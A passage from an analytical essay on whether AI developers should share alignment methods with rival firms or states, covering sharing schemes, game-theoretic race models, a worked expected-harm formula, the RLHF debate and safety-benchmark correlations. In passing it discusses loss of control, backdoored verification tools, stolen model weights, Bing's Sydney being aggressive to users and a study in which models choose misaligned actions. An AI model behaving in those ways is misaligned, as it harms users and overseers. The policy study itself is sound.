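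These are good reasons not to let one group hold all the advanced AI, but weaker reasons to help a hostile state. The checks Davidson and colleagues have in mind include legislatures, independent testers and competing suppliers, which can restrain a government from within. A foreign dictatorship with well-controlled AI might deter the leader from attacking it, but would not stop the leader's government from turning on its own citizens. This reply is therefore strongest when the potential recipient is an independent company or a friendly country and the leader's own institutions are weak. It also assumes that the recipient could build a comparable system, since a much weaker one would not restrain the leader.

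### How long secrecy would last

A determined rival may work out the method itself or steal it. Davidson and colleagues think major powers will probably have insiders in one another's leading AI projects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that even the US National Security Agency, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have had severe security breaches.

Someone who steals the weights of an aligned model might not need the alignment method. The stolen model already follows instructions, and the thief can cheaply retrain it to follow different ones. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If the better model follows instructions well, the copy may learn to do so too. Keeping the method secret therefore achieves little if the leading developer cannot also protect its models.

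In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the US led China in model capabilities by several months or more. Delaying rivals' alignment work by a similar length of time would be valuable if the leader used that time to build defences or widen its lead. Amodei and Buterin both think even a small lead might keep growing, because each generation of AI can help design the next.

Withholding would probably cause the shortest delay for the methods that most help misuse. Rivals will look hard for ways to make their systems follow instructions, because customers pay for that. Methods for preventing rare, catastrophic failures have less commercial value, so withholding them might delay a rival for longer, but these are the failures that could lead to loss of control. If a system were so powerful that even a rare failure would make it useless to a conqueror, withholding these methods could also prevent misuse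 for some time.

People who fear a hostile rival can also try to keep it from getting powerful AI. Guest and colleagues want governments to keep malicious actors away from large computing clusters and from the weights of powerful models. Amodei wants democracies to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. None of the five defences he proposes against AI-enabled autocracy involves withholding alignment methods, and he wants developers to publish the problems they find in their models. Anthropic likewise supports talks on AI safety with Chinese experts, preferably while the United States has a large lead in capabilities.

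Limiting a rival's access to chips has a clear advantage over withholding alignment methods, because a rival without enough chips can neither misuse a powerful system nor lose control of one. A rival that has the chips but lacks the alignment methods may still build a powerful system and lose control of it. Withholding the methods makes most sense as a fallback, when a rival is likely to do great harm on purpose and the leader can no longer keep it from building a powerful system.

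## The case for sharing in part or on conditions

A leading developer can practise *selective sharing*, giving some knowledge to everyone, some to chosen recipients and some to nobody. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed this in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He compared AI developers to people racing through a minefield in which one explosion could kill everybody. The careful runners want everyone to know where the mines are, but they also want to stay ahead of the careless ones.

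Karnofsky would widely share warnings about the dangers of AI and safety techniques that have worked. He would be more selective with demonstrations of what the most advanced systems can do. A frightening demonstration might persuade a government to slow its developers down, but a careless company might take it as a reason to race harder or as a guide to which abilities to aim for. He would keep a system's weights secret from everyone outside its developer, because a hacker who obtained them would in effect have stolen the system.

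Under this scheme a leader would normally publish an alignment method, a position close to Bostrom's. But Karnofsky expected hard cases, because some information helps people both build AI systems and make them safer. He gave no rule for these cases, but he wanted companies to set up internal processes for deciding what to publish, and to start early because their first attempts would probably be clumsy.

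The scheme also deals better with careless rivals than with hostile ones, because Karnofsky sorted developers by how seriously they take the risk of misalignment. A military programme that took this risk very seriously would count as cautious, even if it planned to misuse the system it had aligned.

### Safety research that rival states could do together

Bucknall and colleagues look for areas of technical safety research in which rival states, such as the United States and China, could cooperate without much danger. They consider four risks:

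- The work could advance the global frontier, making the best AI systems anywhere more capable.
- It could advance the rival in particular and so reduce the leader's advantage.
- It could expose other sensitive information, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could create openings for harmful acts, such as planting a backdoor or misusing shared computers.

Sharing a new discovery that helps both sides equally advances the frontier but leaves the gap between them unchanged. Sharing a technique that the leader has used for years narrows the gap without advancing the frontier. Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research on the risks of advancing the frontier and narrowing the gap.

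| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

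Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Confirming a claim does little to make a model more capable, and the two sides can agree in advance what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries could fly over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification still carries risks. An inspector in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner might build a hidden flaw into a verification tool to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

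Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They carry little risk because the two sides are mostly writing down what they both already know.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A rival could use a computing cluster built for safety experiments to train a harmful system, although its partners would be more likely to notice on a shared cluster than on a private one. Evaluations are risky partly because a good test has to draw out a model's best performance. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A rival that learned such a technique from a shared test could use it to get better performance from its own models. A test for a dangerous capability also lets anyone who wants that capability measure their progress towards it.

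These ratings cover only the risks of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits or advise rivals against cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. An area can be low-risk simply because little is shared. If a leader helped its rival only with protocols, for example, the rival would learn little about how to control a powerful system.

They also did not assess alignment training methods separately. Their four risks suggest that these methods would be harder to share than verification or protocols. Sharing a method the leader already uses does not advance the global frontier, but it could help the rival a good deal. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers can repurpose safety advances to make a system more suitable for deployment, and a better training method might do this directly. The details could also reveal how the leader trains its models. The rival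 would have few opportunities to do harm if the leader only sent a document, but more if the rival's engineers worked on the leader's systems.

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) covers alignment methods that American and Chinese experts could discuss in unofficial meetings, known as "track II" talks. Guest and Williams think the experts could safely discuss methods that add little capability, such as ways to keep several AI systems safe when they interact, to stop a system seeking too much influence, and to notice when a system is behaving in a potentially hazardous way. They are more worried about methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which could also make a rival's offensive systems more useful.

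Methods that stop an AI system from seeking influence seem especially suitable for sharing, because they address loss of control and have less obvious commercial value. But like other alignment methods, they could make a hostile army more willing to rely on AI.

Guest and Williams also warn that experts who discuss which problems their laboratories are working on may unintentionally reveal how capable their country's systems are or where those systems are vulnerable. A leader that shares knowledge only on "safe" topics therefore still has to monitor what its experts say about them.

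### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a deal in which the leader shares some of its technology and the rival agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

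The model has two states, one of which starts ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Each ordinary discovery brings a lasting benefit, which is larger for a state that has the discovery to itself. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce transformative AI. The first state to get there receives a lasting reward, and the other suffers a lasting loss. At the end of each period, the leading state can share any amount of its extra knowledge with the other.

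Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the rival an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. It does not share the final discovery. If the leader stops sharing or the rival starts researching, the deal ends permanently and they go back to competing.

If the leader shares its discoveries on the condition that the rival stops experimenting, the rival gets tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting. The leader gains from the deal if these benefits are worth more to it than keeping its discoveries to itself.

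In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the two states can make a deal if the leader is two discoveries ahead, but not if it is one or three ahead. The example assumes that a state doing research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and that each advance at the frontier has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. The loss from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it. Solving the model with their values gives the expected payoffs below, where 1 is the cost of one period's research. These payoffs leave out the value of knowledge the states already have. The leader's payoffs are for the point just after an ordinary discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

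| Leader's advantage | Rival races | Rival accepts the deal | Leader stops sharing | Leader shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 1.7 | −2.4 | 40.8 | 43.9 | Rival races |
| 2 discoveries | −4.7 | −2.4 | 43.1 | 43.9 | Deal holds |
| 3 discoveries | −8.2 | −2.4 | 44.4 | 43.9 | Leader stops sharing |

A rival that is one discovery behind has a good chance of overtaking the leader, so it prefers to race. A leader that is three ahead has little fear of losing, so it would rather keep its discoveries and accept the extra accidents. Both states prefer the deal only when the gap is two discoveries.

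Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing to a quarter of its original value, the rival would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would not offer one because it no longer has enough to fear from a race.

According to the paper's abstract, when the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The full result is narrower and applies when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the rival would keep researching however far behind it fell. If they are worth less than this, a large enough gap can prevent a race without any deal, because the rival gives up. If they are worth too much, no gap will prevent a race. In between, a leader that is far ahead may still share if it badly wants to avoid the accidents that the rival's research would cause.

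#### Cheating and payment

The basic model assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager also examine a version in which the rival can do research secretly while still receiving the leader's discoveries. This sometimes makes a deal impossible. In other cases the rival still prefers to comply, because secret research costs money and an accident would expose it. In another version, the rival cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader promises to hand over one discovery at regular intervals. This can work too, but the deal may collapse through bad luck, because if the leader has nothing new to give, the rival cannot tell whether the leader is cheating.

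A leader might prefer to pay the rival in money, but the rival would fall further behind while it was not researching, and eventually the leader might have no reason to go on paying. A rival that foresees this may refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the rival close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

This also means that the leader never becomes safe from the rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds, in a related model, that a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A leader that shares too much might therefore bring forward the accidents it is trying to prevent.

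Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted the treaty only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that US intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within ten years. The final treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968, promised these countries access to peaceful nuclear technology.

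The treaty shows that states can agree to such an exchange, but it is less clear how much the exchange achieved. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, but also that countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Security guarantees from allies also discouraged some countries from building a bomb.

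#### Whether alignment methods would work as payment

In the model, the leader offers the rival ordinary technology. The model leaves out investment in AI safety, although Stafford and Trager expect a deal to reduce the pressure to cut corners on it. A leader that offered alignment methods instead would find it hard to make a credible threat to stop sharing them if the rival broke its promise and started building a powerful system. The rival would then need the methods most, to avoid losing control. A leader that feared that outcome might go on sharing, and a rival that expected this would have little reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager similarly argue that others may not believe threats to do something unsafe from organisations that try to make a race safer.

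A single alignment method would also be a poor reward for restraint, because the rival could take it and carry on racing. The leader would need a series of discoveries to release over time. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular advances on a schedule. It seems more promising to share the less dangerous alignment methods freely and reward restraint with other benefits, such as civilian technology. The leader could then withdraw those benefits without making an accident more likely, because the rival would still have the shared alignment methods.

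*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a different way to limit a race, in which the rival promises nothing. It follows Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow capabilities development so that safety work can catch up. In the model, the trailing firm always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The leader does not have to pay its rival to stop, because the modelled danger depends on how far the more capable firm has outrun safety research. The model therefore leaves out the risk that a less capable rival causes a disaster through carelessness. It also assumes that safety research advances at a fixed speed, so it cannot show how much sharing alignment methods would help.

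### Ways of handing over a method

After deciding what to share, a leader must decide how. Publishing a method reaches the most developers, including ones the leader has never heard of, but the leader cannot take it back or require promises in exchange. A published method may also go unused. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) warns that developers may overlook public safety research, lack the technical skill to apply it, or run out of time to adapt it to a system it was not designed for.

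Published research may also affect the AI systems that developers build later. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and some of it describes how AI systems might misbehave. Some researchers worry that training a model on these descriptions will make it more likely to behave that way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training fairly small models on text containing different amounts of discussion about AI. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of imaginary situations. On one set of questions, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced this to 31%. Adding artificial documents in which AI systems behaved well, without removing anything, reduced it to 9%.

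This is some evidence that writing about AI can influence how models behave, but it is weak evidence against publishing alignment research. The text that the researchers removed included news and science fiction as well as technical work. They also trained one model on extra stories of AI misbehaviour. After the kind of further training companies normally do, it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Developers may be able to offset any harm by adding good examples, and it would be a pity to lose useful safety research over a problem they can fix.

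Tests are harder to publish safely. Bucknall and colleagues note that a model can get an inflated score if its training data overlaps with the test. A developer can filter published test material out of its own training data, but it cannot make its rivals do the same. This is a good reason to publish a test's general approach but keep its questions private.

A private transfer keeps the material off the internet and lets the leader choose who gets it. In the early 1960s, the United States privately shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. The leader's engineers can also answer questions and help adapt the method to the rival's system. But the rival may pass the method on, and other developers that need it don't receive it. Competition law can restrict private arrangements between companies, and export controls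 can restrict transfers between countries.

A third party could pass methods between developers that do not want to deal with each other directly. Guest and colleagues suggest that findings that also improve capability be shared only with groups working to reduce AI risks, and think national AI safety institutes might organise the exchange. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could do something similar for companies. For states, Stafford and Trager imagine an international agency that shares knowledge with countries that promise not to do certain kinds of research.

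A go-between could check that recipients keep to the conditions, but both sides would have to trust it. China and the United States each have little reason to trust an institute in the other country with their secrets. It may also be hard to give a finding only to people who work on safety, because many of them work for companies that build advanced AI, and their colleagues outside safety may want the same finding.

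The leader could instead supply a tool or test without revealing how it works. It might test a rival's model on questions the rival has never seen and report only the results, so the rival could not train the model to pass those particular questions. The rival's own secrets would be more exposed, though, because the leader would need access to the model. Bucknall and colleagues cite early work on secure testing environments that keep the test data private, which would protect the leader's questions. The rival would need similar protection for its model.

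This approach suits methods for checking a system better than methods for training one. A test can show a developer that its model is unsafe without showing how to fix it. The leader could go further and let the rival use an aligned model over the internet without sharing the weights or the training method. But a foreign army is unlikely to run its weapons on a system that its enemy can switch off.

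Access of this kind would also be a weak basis for a deal. Stafford and Trager mention it as an alternative to paying the rival, and it has much the same drawback. The rival would not learn how to build the technology, so it would fall behind while it kept its promise not to compete. The leader could then cut off access with less fear that the rival would resume the race. A rival might gladly use a borrowed safety test, but it would probably want knowledge it could keep before giving up a powerful AI programme of its own.

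## What the decision depends on: a worked calculation

People can agree that an alignment method prevents accidents and makes misuse easier, and still disagree about whether to share it. They are guessing differently about how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Writing the guesses into a formula makes it easier to see where they differ:

H = q[rL + (1 − r)mM]

H is the expected harm from one rival, which means the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The other letters stand for:

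- q, the chance that the rival deploys a powerful system;
- r, the chance that it then loses control of the system;
- m, the chance that it misuses a system it does control;
- L and M, the harm from loss of control and the harm from misuse.

The part in square brackets is the expected harm if the rival deploys a system. If the rival never deploys one, or controls it and uses it well, the harm is zero. Sharing an alignment method should lower r but may raise q. By this measure, the leader should share if sharing lowers H.

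### The base case

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that loss of control causes 100 units of harm and misuse causes 30. A rival that keeps control of its system has a 30% chance of misusing it. Without the method, the rival has a 50% chance of deploying a system and, if it does, a 40% chance of losing control of it. With the method, those chances are 80% and 10%.

Without sharing: H = 0.5 × [0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 30] = 0.5 × 45.4 = 22.7

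With sharing: H = 0.8 × [0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 30] = 0.8 × 18.1 = 14.5

In this calculation, sharing is the better choice even though the rival builds more often. Sharing reduces the expected harm from a deployed system from 45.4 to 18.1, so it would be the worse choice only if it made deployment more than 2.5 times as likely.

In this example, sharing hardly changes the overall chance of a disaster, which stays between 29% and 30%, but it replaces most of the risk of losing control with a risk of misuse. Without sharing, there is a 20% chance that the rival deploys a system and loses control of it, and a 9% chance that it deploys one and misuses it. With sharing, these become 8% and about 22%. Sharing is the better choice here because, in the base case, misuse is assumed to be much less harmful than loss of control.

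### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change to the base case | H without sharing | H with sharing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 14.5 | Share |
| Misuse is as bad as loss of control (M = 100) | 29.0 | 29.6 | Almost a tie |
| Fear cuts q without sharing to 0.3 | 13.6 | 14.5 | Withhold |
| Leakage raises q with sharing to 1 | 22.7 | 18.1 | Share |
| The method fails to lower r for the rival | 22.7 | 36.3 | Withhold |

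#### How bad misuse is, and how likely

Withholding is the better choice once M passes about 95. Some people would put M above that. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, leans towards the view in its title. It argues that developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, whereas a person who seizes control of the world is likely to be unusually selfish, and may be vengeful or sadistic. It also gives a counterargument, that if an AI system has taken over, its training has probably failed badly. In the LessWrong discussion of the note, one commenter recalled that most people who had considered the question earlier had concluded that human takeover was probably better.

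If M were 150, withholding would be the better choice, 33.5 to 40.4. But M has to cover all the misuse a rival might commit, and most of it would be much less severe than taking over the world.

Even when misuse is as bad as loss of control, sharing is the worse choice only because it makes the rival more likely to deploy. If the probability of deployment, q, were 0.5 either way, expected harm would be lower with sharing (18.5) than without it (29.0), because a rival that controls its system may choose not to misuse it.

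The base case may underestimate the chance of misuse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. The average estimate was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralisation of power and about 17% for misaligned AI. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 12%, 11% and 9%.

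These figures cover the whole world, not one rival, and they count every catastrophe above the threshold equally, so they don't give values for m or M. They do suggest that misuse is at least as likely as loss of control, whereas in the base case without sharing it is less than half as likely. Raising m to 0.67 makes the two equally likely without sharing. Sharing is then still the better choice, but only narrowly, at 22.4 against 26.0.

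Sharing might also raise m, because a ruler may be more tempted to misuse a system that obeys reliably. With the other numbers unchanged, m would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.68 before withholding became the better choice.

#### How often the rival deploys a system

Withholding is the better choice in the base case if fear of losing control alone cuts the value of q without sharing below about 0.32. That would take a lot of fear, because the rival would deploy a system 80% of the time if it had the method, and fear would have to stop it in about six out of ten of those cases.

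Some people doubt that fear has this much effect. In *Possible responses to discovering a possible infohazard*, a discussion on LessWrong, several commenters wanted to publish any solution to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from humans, because they expected companies to build powerful AI with or without a solution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high enough risk rules out racing.

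In the base case, sharing would still win by 18.1 to 22.7 even if leakage made deployment certain. But leaked capability could also make the rival's system more powerful, and if that increased both L and M by more than about a quarter, withholding would win. Withholding would also win, by 29.0 to 37.0, if leakage made deployment certain and misuse were as bad as loss of control.

Sharing could raise q even if no capability leaked, because it reveals the leader's progress to the rival. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that warns the public about a dangerous capability without giving any technical details. A competitor may infer that the laboratory is well ahead and speed up to catch it. In one of Ding's numerical examples, the competitor speeds up after 61% of public warnings. The share falls to 8% if the laboratory can also report confidentially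 to a smaller group of defenders.

News of an alignment breakthrough might have a similar effect on a rival. A confidential channel would be less useful in this case because the rival itself has to receive the method, but the channel could keep the news from other competitors.

#### How far the risk of losing control falls

In the base case, the method has to reduce r from 0.4 to below about 0.21. Cutting r roughly in half is therefore enough, even though the rival deploys more often.

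Published guesses about r can be much higher. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe with almost no safety effort, falling to 40% after a 12-month pause. If these were the values of r without and with sharing, sharing would be slightly better, at 36.3 compared with 38.6 for not sharing. But the improvement in that paper comes from extra time, and a document sent to a rival might achieve much less.

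Sharing safety knowledge might not reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which every developer learns of a safety breakthrough, but AI systems end up just as risky as before. Because each developer is trying to beat the others, they use the breakthrough to build more capable systems instead of safer ones. This is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous.

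In the model, risk does fall when a developer cannot trade extra safety for more performance. A very careless developer may be in this position because it is already building the most capable system it can. A large enough safety improvement can bring more careful developers to the same limit. A small improvement may therefore reduce risk more when shared with a reckless rival than with a fairly careful one.

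### The values behind each position

The main positions on sharing correspond to different values in the formula. These values are also invented, but they follow each side's assumptions.

| Position | Changes to the base case | H without sharing | H with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the method | q = 0.8 either way | 36.3 | 14.5 |
| Withhold it from a hostile state | m = 0.8, M = 100 | 44.0 | 65.6 |
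| Share on conditions | Conditions keep q at 0.5 | 22.7 | 9.1 |

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* assumes that q hardly changes, because alignment methods don't help anyone train bigger models. The LessWrong commenters reach the same result by assuming that rivals will build anyway. If q stays the same, sharing is better whenever L is greater than m times M. With L at 100 and m at 0.3, withholding would be better only if misuse were more than three times as bad as loss of control.

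In the case for withholding, the rival is likely to misuse its system and could do enormous harm with it, so an excellent alignment method achieves little. Even if q stayed at 0.5, sharing would lower H only from 44.0 to 41.0, and a small increase in q would cancel that reduction.

People who favour conditional sharing hope to lower r without raising q, for example through a pact like the one that Stafford and Trager model. Selective sharing lets the leader choose recipients with a low m, so a leader who applies the same formula to two rivals could share with only one of them.

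### What the formula leaves out

H covers only harm from the rival. If sharing brings the rival closer, the leader may hurry and lose control of its own system. Sharing lowers H by 8.2 in the base case, so the benefit would disappear if the leader's own chance of losing control rose by about eight percentage points. *Information in Risky Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, models a race in which both the winner and the loser can cause a disaster. Each side then gets less benefit from its own caution, and the total risk rises. The paper also warns against relying too much on any single model, including its own, and this five-input formula deserves even less trust.

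Nor does H count misuse by the leader, which withholding could make more likely.

A rival that steals the method will probably end up much like one that received it. If the rival has a 50% chance of stealing it, the expected harm from withholding in the base case is 18.6 instead of 22.7. The possibility of theft makes the leader's choice matter less, but it changes which choice is better only if a rival that steals the method would do better or worse with it than one that received it. For instance, a rival that steals only part of the method may gain the confidence to deploy a system without much ability to control it.

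The formula also ignores timing, even though withholding may only delay the rival. The assumed benefit of a 12-month pause shows how valuable some people think extra time could be.

Both risks grow with the number of rivals. If there were three independent rivals, each like the one in the base case, giving all of them the method would reduce the chance that at least one loses control from 49% to 22% but increase the chance that at least one misuses its system from 25% to 52%. The rivals would also affect one another. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing the same resources among more firms makes them spend more on speed and less on safety. If sharing keeps more competitors in the race, r may fall by less than the leader expects.

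Finally, the rival decides whether to deploy based on its estimate of r, which may be wrong. Suppose the method leads the rival to believe that r is 0.1, so q rises to 0.8, but r is actually 0.3. H is then 29.0, which is worse than the 22.7 from withholding, even though the method makes each system safer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that such false confidence could also make misuse easier, because people who think a system is safe take fewer precautions.

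### Three questions of fact

How M compares with L is partly a moral judgement, and m depends mostly on who the rival is. Much of the remaining disagreement is about three factual questions. The first is how much capability leaks when a leader shares an alignment method, and whether sharing makes the rival's system more powerful as well as more likely to be built. The second is how often fear of losing control would stop a rival that lacks the method. The third is how far r falls when the rival uses the method. The leader can test the method on its own systems, but the rival will apply it to a different system with different staff, and may respond to any extra safety by going faster.

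## Whether alignment methods can be separated from capabilities

An alignment method can help a rival build stronger AI directly, by improving a system's performance. It can also help indirectly, by making a system reliable enough to deploy. Customers pay for a system they can trust, and the rival can spend that money on developing a more capable one.

A leader can check for the direct effect fairly easily by testing a model on maths or coding before and after applying the method. The indirect effect depends on what was stopping the rival from using its system, which the leader often won't know. In the worked calculation, both effects raise the chance that the rival deploys a system (q), and the direct effect can also raise the harm the system might do (L and M).

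### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known safety method that also helped its developers commercially. Before developers adopted it, large language models mostly learned to continue internet text, so they often treated an instruction as the start of a document. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more ideas for stories, as if it were completing a list of writing exercises.

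Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give this example and describe how OpenAI changed the model's behaviour. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer a person would prefer.
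3. The main model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored its answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the main model to earn higher scores, without anyone having to read the answers.

They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when it was supposed to rely on a supplied text. The final training of the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

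It is less clear that the model had become more capable. The training made it worse on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though the researchers reduced this "alignment tax" by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in. GPT-3 could also do many of the same tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions, the preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from making existing abilities easier to use.

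The difference might not matter to a rival, because a developer that could not afford to train the larger model could have satisfied many of the same customers with one less than a hundredth of its size. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method also made misuse easier. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to write something toxic, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

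### The dispute over its effects

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had trained in much the same way. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Some people who worried about AI risk thought safety researchers had helped start a race.

Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers had to try the basic method before they could make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work people cannot easily judge. Several of the more ambitious proposals use the same techniques. He also expected companies to develop RLHF themselves once it became commercially important. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and on early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a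 few days.

He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it less useful, because people would underestimate what AI could do, invest less in it for a while, and then catch up abruptly when they discovered their mistake. He preferred faster progress early on to a sudden jump later, partly because he expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had more dangerous systems to study.

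The main critic in the comments replied that the method was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how much the underlying models had improved. He thought training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well.

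Christiano and the critic disagreed less when they compared the $10 billion with total investment in AI, which the critic put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The critic also worried that Google and Microsoft were now racing each other, which an estimate in weeks does not capture.

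Comparing two of OpenAI's earlier models gives a rough test of how much reinforcement learning mattered. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and used reinforcement learning with a reward model for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. But the two models may also have learned from different data. Both also relied on human ratings, so comparing them cannot show how much OpenAI gained from human feedback as a whole.

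The critic found stronger evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which was aggressive towards users in early 2023. If Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning, as one commenter guessed, then training by imitation alone had not produced a product that a large company could safely sell. Others replied that Microsoft might just have trained it badly. If the critic was right, much of reinforcement learning's commercial value came from preventing embarrassing failures, which average scores on ordinary tests can miss.

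Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work made no difference if companies would have developed the method anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something earlier can matter a lot, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This seems right, but it also weakens his defence a little, because if the work brought the safety benefits forward by years, it may have brought the commercial benefits forward too.

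The dispute combines two events that are separate for a leader deciding what to share. OpenAI published a method, and it released a very popular product. The product would have attracted competitors even if OpenAI had kept the method secret. Papers on the method had been public since 2017, yet the critic believed that by the time of ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had built its own version, and it had many former OpenAI staff. If the critic was right, rivals made little use of the published method until they saw that it could make money.

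### Safety scores and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) also looked for a connection between safety and capability across many models. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, using a statistical technique that finds the main way in which the models differ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

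A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
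| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking acts in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

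About half of the safety benchmarks examined in "Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" tracked capability closely. A developer could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". Even two measures of the same property could differ in how closely they tracked capability. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right, one common measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among language models, and another had only 20.1%.

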